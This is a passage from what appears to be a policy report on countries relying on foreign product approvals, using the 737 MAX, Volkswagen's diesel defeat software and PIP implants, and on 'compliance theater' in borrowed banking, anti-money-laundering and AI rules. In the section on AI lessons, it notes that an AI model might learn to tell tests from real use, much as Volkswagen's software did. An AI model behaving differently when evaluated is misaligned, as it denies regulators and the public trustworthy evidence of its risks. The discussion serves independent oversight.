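| How it came out | Two crashes | University road tests, then US regulators | Surgeons' reports and a French inspection |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Most countries build no airliners and rely mainly on the authority in the country that makes an aircraft to approve its design. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international aviation, they recognize airworthiness certificates from countries that meet the treaty's minimum standards. Some review a foreign design before admitting the aircraft, but they usually check only selected points. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the authority for Boeing, and it approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017. By then, according to Fortune (2019), the FAA had defined what was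 airworthy for decades.

The MAX's flight software included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. A reading from one faulty sensor could set it off. The FAA later asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then changed it to work at low speeds too. The change made a fairly mild system much more aggressive, but parts of the safety paperwork still described the earlier design.

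The FAA had let Boeing employees make many of the safety findings on its behalf. The panel criticized the FAA office overseeing Boeing for having too few experienced engineers and knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA. It did not object to delegation in principle, since most aviation authorities delegate such work.

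Information about MCAS also disappeared from the draft flight crew manual during certification, so the FAA group that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the software. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, but the crews in the two crashes did not respond that way.

A foreign regulator could not have found much of this by reading the FAA's file more carefully. Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted. The panel of 28 members and a chair spent two weeks reviewing Boeing's compliance records and still had difficulty telling whether Boeing had fully shown compliance.

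The rules themselves were part of the problem. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and US rules did not require a new assessment of parts that the changes did not affect. The panel concluded that the FAA had followed this procedure, and that the procedure worked well for individual changes but poorly for their combined effects. Its chair wrote to the FAA that compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety" when systems interact in unforeseen ways.

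On October 29, 2018, a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea shortly after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, telling crews what to do if the aircraft's trim moved without their command. Airlines elsewhere kept flying the MAX. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed shortly after takeoff in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

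This time other countries acted before the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, while the FAA still said it was airworthy. South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* lists Ethiopia, Indonesia, Singapore and the European Union among those that followed. The UK and Australia also broke with the FAA, and New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam joined them on March 13, according to Fortune. The FAA at first said there was "no basis" for a grounding, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). It grounded the aircraft on March 13, citing new evidence from the crash site.

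None of these regulators had tested MCAS or knew for certain what had gone wrong. They knew that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after takeoff within five months, and they had kept the power to decide differently from the FAA. Reliance should work this way, but they used that power only after 346 people had died. They had accepted the FAA's original approval and, after the first crash, its remedy.

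Foreign regulators had reason to trust the FAA before the 737 MAX crashes. When the panel reported, US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years, and repeating a five-year certification program in every importing country would have been expensive. But the FAA had earned its reputation with earlier aircraft, and a regulator in Jakarta or Addis Ababa had no easy way to learn that the FAA understood the MAX less well.

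Nine foreign regulators, including those of Indonesia, China, Brazil and the EU, got a closer look afterwards through their members on the panel. The FAA did not ask the panel to decide when the MAX should fly again. The panel made twelve main recommendations, including that the FAA work with other authorities to revise the rules on changed designs and that it share safety information as widely as possible after an accident. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that investigations identified seven safety issues and that Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight control computers at the same time.

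In December 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA had cleared the MAX to fly again the month before. The EU's aviation agency ran its own flight tests and did not clear the plane until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023. At least for this aircraft, the larger importers had stopped relying on the FAA's approval alone.

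### Diesel cars

Far more countries have adopted Europe's car emissions rules than its AI rules. *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel NOx emissions* (2017), a study of eleven large vehicle markets, reported that more than 70 percent of vehicles sold worldwide were certified to EU standards. Australia, Brazil, India, Russia and South Korea were among the countries that followed those standards.

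The Australian Government's *Vehicle Standard (Australian Design Rule 79/02 — Emission Control for Light Vehicles) 2005* (2005) set out technical requirements and tests in an appendix. As amended in 2010, it also accepted as equivalent a named revision of a United Nations regulation on car emissions, which Europe uses too. This combined two of the forms of borrowing described earlier by putting a static reference inside a deemed-compliance clause. Another clause made several sections of the appendix optional, including the checks on cars coming off the production line and on cars already in use. Manufacturers could still use those procedures to demonstrate compliance.

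European regulators were also less directly involved in testing cars than an importing country might have supposed. A new model needs approval from one national authority before it can be sold in the EU, and that approval is valid in every member state. The authority usually doesn't test the car itself but accredits a technical service, which may run the tests on the carmaker's premises, as the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) explains. When Volkswagen applied to sell cars in Australia, it submitted its European approvals as evidence that the cars met the Australian rule. An Australian official approved the cars on the basis of the documents, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2021). Australia's approval therefore rested on a decision in one European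 country, which might itself have rested on a test in a Volkswagen laboratory.

The laboratory test was easy to recognize because a car on rollers always followed the same driving pattern, covering 11 kilometers in 20 minutes at an average of 34 kilometers per hour. The EU had used this pattern since 1990. Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected the pattern and kept emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) low while the car followed it. These gases cause respiratory illness and help form fine particles and ozone. At all other times, the software switched to a mode with higher emissions. A car with the software therefore passed the test even though the laboratory measured its emissions accurately, and it would have passed the same test in an Australian laboratory.

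Between 2011 and 2015, Volkswagen applied for Australian approvals 171 times, covering 57,082 vehicles. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, later pointed out that the company could not legally have sold the cars there if it had told the truth about their emissions. The emission limit Australia had borrowed from abroad was strict enough to keep the cars out, but Australia had no way of telling that they exceeded it.

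The European Commission's own research center had warned in 2011 that diesel cars emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission set up a working group, which took almost five years to develop a road test. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that most member states ran no additional tests to understand the gap, and that hardly anyone suspected illegal software. EU law had banned such software since 2007, but the inquiry concluded that member states had failed to monitor and enforce the ban.

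A small American study funded by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, led to the discovery. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on Californian highways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third met the limit except on the mountain route.

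The two worst cars also met the limit when tested on rollers at a California state laboratory. The second car emitted 0.016 grams per kilometer there, but averaged 0.26 grams, about 16 times as much, on a mainly highway trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. The engines were warm during the road tests, which should have lowered their emissions. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating in their summary, but the carmaker would have to explain the difference they had found.

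The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not found the problem in its routine testing, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year. But it and California's regulator had the power to insist on an explanation. Every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate, and the two agencies made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company accounted for the results. Volkswagen then admitted using the software. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, issued in September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, some of which emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen soon put the worldwide total at up to 11 million.

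The United States benefited from not depending on Europe's approvals, because a regulator that had promised to accept them would have had to argue with a European authority before it could delay a sale. But having a separate standard was not enough, because the US agencies also needed outsiders to tell them where to look.

South Korea followed EU rules but acted on its own evidence. It was the first country after the United States to announce measures based on its own tests, according to Lee (2015), in *South Korea orders recall of 125,522 Volkswagen vehicles*. Its announcement came about ten weeks after the American one. The environment ministry found that a Tiguan exceeded the emissions limits when the air conditioner was on or the car was accelerating, as Los Angeles Times' *South Korea says VW rigged emissions in 125,000 diesel vehicles* (2015) reported. The official test left out these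 ordinary conditions. South Korea already knew what to look for, but its case shows that a country can adopt a foreign limit and still use its own tests to check compliance.

| Jurisdiction | Its own testing | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Investigated after the university study | A $1.45 billion civil penalty and a $2.8 billion criminal fine, plus payments for cleaner transport |
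| South Korea | Tested after the US announcement | Recalled 125,522 cars and fined Volkswagen 14.1 billion won, about $12 million |
| Australia | Had approved the cars on documents | A penalty of A$125 million under consumer law |
| EU member states | Eight retested diesel cars after the scandal | No penalties under the approval rules by early 2019, though some fines under other laws |

In August 2016, South Korea canceled the certification of another 83,000 vehicles, bringing the total to 209,000, or 68 percent of the cars the company had sold there since 2007, according to Fortune (2016). The second group included gasoline cars, so the total is higher than the number with the diesel software.

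Volkswagen's penalty in Australia came to about A$2,200 per car. The consumer regulator had agreed to A$75 million with the company, but a judge found that amount manifestly inadequate and raised it, and the higher courts left the decision in place. Australia could therefore punish Volkswagen for lying to it, but only after another country had discovered the lie.

Fraud caused only part of the harm. The 2017 study of eleven markets estimated that diesel vehicles emitted 4.6 million tonnes of NOx above their certification limits in 2015, and associated this excess with about 38,000 premature deaths worldwide. Most of the excess was legal, because test procedures allowed vehicles to pollute more in normal driving. Outside the EU, trucks and buses contributed more to the deaths than cars did. A country that adopted the European test would have had much of this pollution even if every carmaker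 had been honest.

The figures for the borrowing countries are less certain than those for Europe because they are not based on a full set of local measurements. For Australia, Brazil, India, Russia and South Korea, the researchers assumed that vehicles performed on the road as they did in the EU, which was reasonable for vehicles built to the same rules.

Europe changed its rules considerably. New models now have to pass a test on public roads, carmakers must declare how their emission controls behave in different conditions, and member states have to check cars already in use. The Commission can test vehicles itself and withdraw approvals, and independent groups may also run tests. Diesels built to the Euro 6 standard had emitted an average of around 450 milligrams of NOx per kilometer on the road. By November 2018, 463 diesel models on sale in Germany had passed the road test at no more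 than 168 milligrams. That was still about twice the laboratory limit of 80, and the European Court of Auditors warned that carmakers might design cars around the new test's boundaries, as they had with the old test.

The EU applied its stricter Euro 6d emissions standard to new models from January 2020, and Australia's equivalent began almost six years later, in December 2025. A vehicle with a UN approval still counts as complying, according to the explanatory statement to the Australian Government's *Vehicle Standard (Australian Design Rule 79/05)* (2024). Manufacturers must now keep documents on their emission-control strategies and give them to the government on request. But Australia still relies partly on European judgments, because manufacturers can sometimes settle doubts about a strategy with written advice from an EU or UK authority, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's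 *Supporting information requirements for ADR 79/05* (2026).

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the EU, it needed a certificate from a notified body, a private organization that a member state authorizes to assess medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. PIP used TÜV Rheinland of Germany, which reviewed the design documents and audited the company's quality system. PIP could then put the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on its implants and sell them in every EU country. The mark also helped PIP sell in Latin America and other regions where regulators gave weight to European certification.

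From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, and employees hid the industrial silicone and the related records before the auditors arrived. During those years TÜV Rheinland did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested. Checking the company's silicone purchases might have exposed the fraud.

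French surgeons noticed that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. The French medicines and devices agency inspected the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved silicone and took the implants off the market. The UK's regulator warned surgeons within days, and regulators in other importing countries also acted on the French discovery. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women in about 65 countries were affected. A UK expert group later found that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic or caused cancer.

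The Food and Drug Administration had never approved PIP's silicone implants, but it inspected the company's French factory in 2000 because PIP also wanted to sell saline implants in the United States. It then sent PIP a warning letter about serious manufacturing failures. The letter would have given any regulator who read it a reason to question the European certificate, although it would not have revealed the industrial silicone, because it concerned a different product and predated most of the fraud.

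Victims sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force required notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records only if there were signs that a device might not comply. A foreign regulator that took the certificate as proof of what the implants contained was therefore relying on a check that the certifier had no general duty to make.

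The EU's new medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to make surprise visits at least once every five years and to test samples. Brazil had already begun requiring breast implants to be certified under its own national system in 2012, so a European certificate was no longer enough.

### Aviation standards that countries borrow successfully

The three failures are famous partly because they are unusual. Nobody counts the safe aircraft, cars and implants that countries admitted because they had a foreign certificate, so a list of scandals makes reliance on foreign standards look worse than it is. Aviation is the best example of this reliance working well. Almost every country bases its aviation rules on standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. Airlines worldwide averaged one fatal crash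 for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

ICAO also checks whether countries implement the standards they have adopted. Under its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which began in 1999, auditors ask each government several hundred questions about areas such as legislation, pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. They look for evidence that the government has, for example, enough qualified inspectors and a way to resolve the problems those inspectors find. A country's score is the percentage of questions it answers satisfactorily. The world average has been a little under 70 percent in recent years, so even in aviation, countries typically have only about two-thirds of the oversight that auditors look for.

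ICAO publishes the scores, and a bad one can have consequences. The EU bans airlines from countries whose oversight it distrusts, and the US aviation authority similarly rates foreign regulators. Indonesia was under an EU ban for years. Its audit score rose from about 45 percent in 2014 to about 80 percent in 2017, and the EU lifted its last restrictions in 2018.

In ICAO's analyses, countries with higher oversight scores generally have fewer accidents, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to oversight. Countries with low scores also tend to be poorer, with older aircraft and worse airports. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a small country's record is weak evidence of how safe it is. Suppose a country has 100,000 flights a year and matches a world average of one fatal crash for every 2.5 million flights. It would expect one crash every 25 years. If poor oversight made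 flying there three times as dangerous, it would still have about a 30 percent chance of going a decade without one. The relation between scores and accidents can therefore be seen only by comparing many countries, which also differ in other ways that affect safety.

The audit is also limited because it assesses a government's oversight and does not retest aircraft, as the 737 MAX showed. The United States had a score above 90 percent when the FAA approved the MAX, and Indonesia had greatly improved its score the year before the Lion Air crash. Better inspectors in Jakarta could make sure that an airline followed the manual when it maintained its aircraft and trained its pilots, but they could not prepare pilots for software that the manual left out.

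### Which lessons carry over to AI?

AI models differ from these products in ways that make reliance harder. Approving the 737 MAX took almost five years, and an airliner then stays in service for decades. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that spends half a year studying a foreign evaluation may finish after the model has been replaced. Engineers also broadly agree on how to test a wing or measure exhaust, while AI evaluators do not agree on how to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

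The biggest difference between aviation and AI is the accident record. Aviation regulators knew how many flights had taken place and how many had ended in a crash, so two crashes of a new aircraft model stood out immediately. AI has no equivalent count, and few countries have enforceable rules on reporting serious incidents. The countries that grounded the MAX after its second crash responded well, but waiting for a second event would be unacceptable for the gravest frontier risks, such as an engineered pandemic.

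Regulators can also ground an aircraft more easily than they can stop an AI model from being used. An airliner has a registration number and has to land somewhere, whereas a downloaded model can keep running without any regulator knowing.

Some lessons depend much less on the product, such as the diesel case, which shows that a test can mislead when the product being tested can recognize it. Volkswagen needed engineers to write software that detected the test, but an AI model may learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it. An adopting state that repeats a developer's published test could get the same misleading result, just as a second laboratory would have with the Volkswagens. It would learn more from a small test of its own that the developer has not seen, in the local language and in conditions that resemble real use. South Korea ran this kind of test when it checked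 diesel cars with the air conditioner on.

This remedy has limits for frontier risk because the most dangerous AI capabilities have no full equivalent of the road test. Thompson and colleagues could measure exhaust on a public road because a few days of extra pollution did little harm. Evaluators cannot test a model by letting people try to make a pathogen with its help, so they have to use safer substitute tasks. The remedy is more useful for checking whether safeguards work in the version of a model that local people use.

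Boeing changed the MCAS software during certification, and people who approved related parts of the aircraft did not know enough about the change. An AI developer can similarly retrain a model after an evaluation, give it new tools or switch off a filter without changing the model's name. A country that accepts foreign evaluations could therefore accept them only for the exact version and safeguards tested, and require the developer to report later changes. This would add a few lines to a statute and require no laboratory, but the country would still need someone to read the reports and judge which changes mattered.

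The PIP breast implant case is the closest parallel to ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which also covers a company's procedures and not its product. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system while the factory was filling implants with unapproved silicone. PIP had to deceive its auditors to do this, but an AI developer could release a dangerous model while honestly following its documented procedures.

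In all three cases, the checkers depended on the company they were checking. Boeing employed the people who made findings for the FAA, carmakers hired the technical services, and PIP paid TÜV Rheinland. This does not prove any of them was corrupt, and companies pay for most of the certification that works well. But the people who exposed the diesel and PIP problems did not depend on the manufacturers in this way. Outside evaluators of AI often depend on developers for access, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, although it did not. Before relying on a foreign evaluation, an adopting state should find out who paid for it, who could have stopped its publication and what the evaluators were not allowed to see.

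Adopting states should also be careful about promising to accept foreign results. China, Australia and the others could ground the MAX because they had kept the right to disagree with the FAA after accepting its approval. Malaysia's trade agreement rules out additional conformity assessment for US goods. That clause might still allow an emergency ban, but it would make it harder to ask for another test before anything had gone wrong, which is when testing a frontier model would be most useful.

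## When does borrowed regulation become compliance theater?

Borrowed regulation becomes compliance theater when a law looks complete but the firms it covers behave as they would have without it. This can happen because a ministry copies a rule sincerely but lacks the staff to apply it, or because it adopts the rule to please foreign lenders and never plans to apply it. AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured how often either happens, but banking rules, money laundering rules and older legal codes have much longer records. In those fields, gaps between written rules and practice are common but vary a great deal between countries.

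### Why rules and practice come apart

The oldest of the main explanations comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), who asked in *Institutionalized Organizations* why organizations such as schools and hospitals adopt formal structures that often have little to do with their daily work. A hospital with the expected departments, policies and professionals attracts funding and avoids accusations of negligence, even if some of those features do nothing for patients. But general rules fit many individual cases badly, so staff who followed them exactly would get less done. The organization therefore keeps its official structure and lets staff work in their own way, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers avoid thorough inspections, which would expose the mismatch, and outsiders usually go along by assuming good faith.

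Decoupling need not be dishonest, since committed staff often keep work running smoothly by ignoring official procedures. Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mostly where outsiders can't easily judge the results. In their example, a government can inspect a car but would find it harder to discredit a high school graduate. Testing a frontier model is more like judging the graduate, because evaluators still disagree about how to measure the most dangerous capabilities. Meyer and Rowan argue for their theory with examples but do not test it.

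*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) applies the idea to governments in poorer countries. It uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for copying the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere to hide that one's own do not. Foreign donors reward visible steps such as a new law or agency, so a government can keep their support for decades without becoming more capable. Donors also tend to give a new agency a full set of duties before it can perform simple ones, which the paper calls "premature load bearing". In the Solomon Islands, an international mission's showcase projects were a modern jail and courthouse. The courthouse was used only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

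Andrew Walter, who studies the politics of finance, puts more weight on deliberate choice. *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* (Walter, 2004) argues that a government is most likely to adopt a rule and quietly excuse firms from it when the rule is expensive for those firms and outsiders can't easily tell whether they comply. A borrowed rule can fail because parliament rejects it, the government chooses not to enforce it, the agency can't or won't carry it out, or firms evade it. These failures are hard to tell apart from outside, and a government that has promised reforms to a lender has good reason to blame its bureaucrats. Walter's later *Governing Finance* describes varying degrees of "mock" compliance in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, where a deep economic crisis and family ownership of firms had made real compliance very costly.

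A borrowed law can also fail when nobody is pretending to comply. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) argues that law works only if people understand it and want to use it. Even a ban on stealing raises questions, such as whether it covers a farmer whose animals overgraze shared land. If citizens and judges don't share the assumptions behind an imported code, people avoid the courts and nobody presses for better ones. Colombia, for example, copied Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly but dropped the requirement for state approval to form a corporation. It restored the requirement at the end of the century, copying Chile, after most other countries had relaxed it.

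| Explanation | What goes wrong | Is anyone pretending? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Organizations keep their official structure separate from daily work | Not necessarily | Results that outsiders can judge |
| Mimicry | Donors reward the look of a working institution, then overload it | Sometimes | Smaller tasks, and rewards for performance |
| Mock compliance | Governments adopt a costly rule and excuse firms from it | Yes | Cheaper compliance or easier monitoring |
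| Transplant effect | Citizens and judges don't understand or want the law | No | Adapting the law before adopting it |

All four can be true of one country, but they call for different remedies. Training inspectors helps a ministry that wants to enforce a rule but can't, though it does little if ministers have told the inspectors to ignore violations.

Walter's argument also suggests that companies will mostly comply with a requirement to hold an AI management certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001, because the certificate is fairly cheap and easy to verify. A duty to run a serious test of a frontier model is more likely to exist only on paper, because the test is expensive and hard for outsiders to verify. Unlike in banking, the developers who would pay for the test are foreign, so they may have less influence over local ministers than domestic banks did. However, the local companies that rent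 their models could lobby on the same side.

### How large is the gap?

Berkowitz and colleagues tested their explanation on 49 countries. They classed ten as origins, which had developed their legal systems mostly on their own, and 39 as transplants. They counted 11 of the transplants as receptive, because these had adapted the foreign law or their people already knew its basic principles, and the other 28 as unreceptive. They then combined five ratings from 1980 to 1995, on subjects such as the courts, corruption and the risk of expropriation, into one index of how well each country's legal institutions worked.

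Unreceptive transplants scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower than the origins, after controlling for legal tradition and OECD membership, while receptive transplants did no worse than the origins. Through weaker institutions, unreceptive borrowing lowered the logarithm of income per person by an estimated 1, which would leave a country with a little over a third of the income of an otherwise similar one. How a country borrowed mattered more than whose law it borrowed, which is discouraging for a one-line reference to a foreign AI standard, because it involves no adaptation.

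But the study can't show that careless borrowing caused the weakness. Eighteen of the 21 origins and receptive transplants belonged to the OECD, compared with four of the 28 unreceptive ones, so the effect of the borrowing method is hard to separate from other differences between rich and poor countries. Colonial rule could also have damaged institutions in other ways. And the study concerns whole legal systems that countries mostly received in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while an AI law is a small addition to an existing one.

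Money laundering rules allow a more direct comparison. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets a global standard of 40 recommendations, and evaluators rate countries separately on their laws and their results. When FATF (2022) compiled ratings for 120 jurisdictions, 76 percent had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012, but only 10 percent had effective supervision. Although 52 percent had adequate rules for identifying companies' real owners, only 9 percent applied them effectively. FATF has criticized many countries for taking a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

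These figures probably exaggerate the gap. FATF updated the legal ratings as countries improved their laws, but the effectiveness ratings date from each country's original evaluation, which could be several years older. FATF also attributes some of the low ratings to lack of time, since many governments had only recently finished their first risk assessments. But more time may not be enough, because the Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss nonprofit that tracks money laundering risk, finds that effectiveness often falls even where technical compliance improves. The gap is growing, particularly for company ownership and financial supervision.

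Pritchett and colleagues found similar gaps in other public services. Mozambique's system for managing public money averaged a B on measures of laws and formal procedures and a C on what officials did in practice. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. In rural areas of several Indian states, 48 percent of teachers were absent when researchers visited in 1996. India began a national program to improve schools in 2001, after which enrollment rose and many buildings improved. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absent teachers was again 48 percent.

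### Borrowed banking rules

The Basel Committee, whose members are regulators from the main financial centers, asks banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets to absorb losses. About 90 percent of the countries in a World Bank survey reported adopting this minimum. Walter compared the official capital ratios of several countries' main banks in early 2002 with the financial strength ratings, from A (strongest) to E, that the credit rating agency Moody's gave them a year later.

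| Country | Average official capital ratio | Moody's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
| United States | 12.4% | B |

Indonesian banks looked much safer than American ones on the official measure but were among the weakest. Much of the difference came from how regulators let banks count bad loans. The Singaporean bank DBS owned a bank in Thailand, and Singapore's regulator made DBS disclose how the Thai bank would look under Singapore's rules. Its bad loans would have been about five times higher, and it would have been insolvent, although it had positive net assets under Thai accounting. AI test scores have a similar weakness when developers count refusals differently.

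Other evidence only partly supports Walter's theory. Eight of the ten major East Asian economies met an International Monetary Fund (IMF) standard for publishing economic data, which is cheap to follow and easy to check. None had fully adopted international accounting standards, which are expensive to follow and hard to check. This supports the idea that cost and ease of checking matter. But the theory predicts that governments will adopt standards like these on paper and ignore them in practice, and most of these governments had not adopted them even on paper.

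The later Basel standards, Basel II and III, are far more complicated. A competent clerk could work out a bank's capital requirement under the first version on the back of an envelope, but a large bank can need more than 200 million calculations under Basel II. The World Bank, the IMF and the Financial Stability Board advised countries with few supervisors to get the basics right first. Even so, 26 of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries had adopted at least one component of the newer standards by 2015. Regulators and politicians often wanted to reassure foreign investors, help local banks expand abroad or keep up with their peers, and reducing financial risk was rarely the main reason for adoption.

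The results were mixed, even though this approach seems likely to produce compliance theater. Interviews with more than 200 regulators, bank employees and experts provide more detail on ten countries and the West African monetary union. By January 2019, all of them except Ethiopia had adopted some of the newer rules. Regulators in Angola, Nigeria and Vietnam did not enforce the rules they had adopted. The other seven adopters were implementing at least part of what they had adopted, though the evidence on how much banks changed their behavior is weaker.

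The number of rules a country adopted was a poor guide to whether it enforced them. Angola and Bolivia had each adopted five of the 18 components, but only Angola's adoption was mock compliance. The same caution applies to counts of AI provisions. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of twenty jurisdictions had at least one provision in each of four areas, but only five had more than one in each.

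### Do management certificates change conduct?

ISO certification doesn't test the product, but research suggests it can still improve how firms perform. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied thousands of American facilities covered by air pollution law. Some were certified under ISO 14001, an environmental standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets procedures rather than limits. The certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others and complied better with the law. The study tried to account for the possibility that cleaner firms are more likely to seek certification, but no statistical adjustment can do this completely.

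Levine and Toffel (2010) compared Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. But their injury costs were not clearly lower, which suggests that a certificate can improve how a business runs without making it much safer.

Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organizations in Canada and found that staff often treated the environmental system as paperwork for the auditors, separate from their jobs. Both findings can be accurate, because thousands of facilities can improve on average even if many of them change very little. The American facilities also faced government inspectors and legal limits on pollution. A country that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 without any rule on what a model may do has no such limits to back up the certificate.

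The best evidence on auditing comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned those plants' auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The law and the limits were the same for both groups, so much of the compliance theater came from letting plants choose and pay their own auditors.

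### Cases where smaller and poorer countries did better

Rules can go unenforced in rich countries too, not only in those that imitate them. For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company without revealing its owner. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that sell shell companies, in more than 180 countries. International rules require such firms to establish a customer's identity. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all.

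Firms that set up companies were much more likely to follow the rules in tax havens than in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms in poorer countries also did better than those in rich ones. A likely reason is that several tax havens had spent years under threat of blacklisting and had begun to license and inspect these firms, while American states had not. Outside pressure had changed conduct in the tax havens, although many people assumed that they complied only for show.

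In the experiment, telling firms about the international rules did not make them more likely to comply. The experiment covers one rule and measures firms' replies to emails, so a firm that asked for nothing at first might have asked for a passport later. Their replies are still a more direct measure of conduct than an expert's rating. FATF found that over 80 percent of its own members, mostly large economies, understood and responded to their risks well, compared with 19 percent of the countries that belong only to its regional partner bodies. These ratings cover much more than shell companies, but they could partly reflect a country's reputation and its skill at presenting itself to evaluators.

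Some countries have also adopted rules on paper and learned to enforce them later. Tanzania opened up its financial sector from 1991 under the influence of the IMF and the World Bank, and its formal commitments to the Basel rules soon went well beyond what it enforced. In 2005, its rules could reasonably have been called theater. They became a priority only from 2009, under a new central bank governor with strong international connections. The central bank then chose parts of Basel II and III to adopt and set different requirements for development banks.

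Japan took more care at the start. It began reorganizing its courts in the 1870s and brought in Western law gradually through court decisions before enacting full codes. Early drafts of the civil code mostly followed French law, but the final version drew mainly on German law and left room for local custom. Berkowitz and colleagues treat this as a model of receptive borrowing. Adopting states can rarely spend decades on an AI law, but they can at least compare several foreign texts before choosing one.

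### Signs of an empty law

Good and bad borrowers can have identical statutes, so the signs of theater have to come from what officials and firms do. The most obvious signs are that nobody inspects anything, nobody ever fails, the agency has no budget for the task, and firms write reports that no authority has to receive. Pritchett and colleagues would expect missing budgets and inspectors, while a regulator that has both and never uses them fits Walter's account better. Another sign, seen in Gujarat, is a suspiciously large number of results just within the limit. A penalty smaller than the cost of compliance is also a warning, because a firm could save money by ignoring the rule.

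The absence of refusals is weaker evidence of compliance theater in frontier AI because there are so few developers. Suppose one in ten safety reports deserves to fail. A conscientious regulator that received 50 reports would have about a half a percent chance of finding none to reject, but with only five reports the chance would be 59 percent. A frontier regulator could therefore go years without a refusal and still be doing its job. The questions it asks developers, and the changes they make in response, would be better evidence of whether it is.

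A new law will show some of these signs simply because it is new. An ordinary delay usually has an end date and an official responsible for the missing piece, such as a list of approved assessors, whereas a gap that the law itself creates will remain until legislators amend the law.

### Korea's AI act as a test

South Korea's Framework Act is a useful test because its duties for the most capable models have been binding since January 22, 2026.

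| Sign | Korea in 2026 | Will time fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| No inspections | Investigations and fines mostly on hold for at least a year | Probably, when the pause ends |
| Nobody covered | No model met the compute standard in September 2025 | Probably, as developers use more compute |
| No staff | A safety institute with about 30 planned staff, but no enforcement powers | Partly |
| Reports nobody must receive | Developers above the threshold report to the science ministry | Not a problem |
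| No definition of failure | The act sets no test or limit for frontier models | Only if the government adds one |
| Penalty too small to matter | A maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000 | Only if the law changes |

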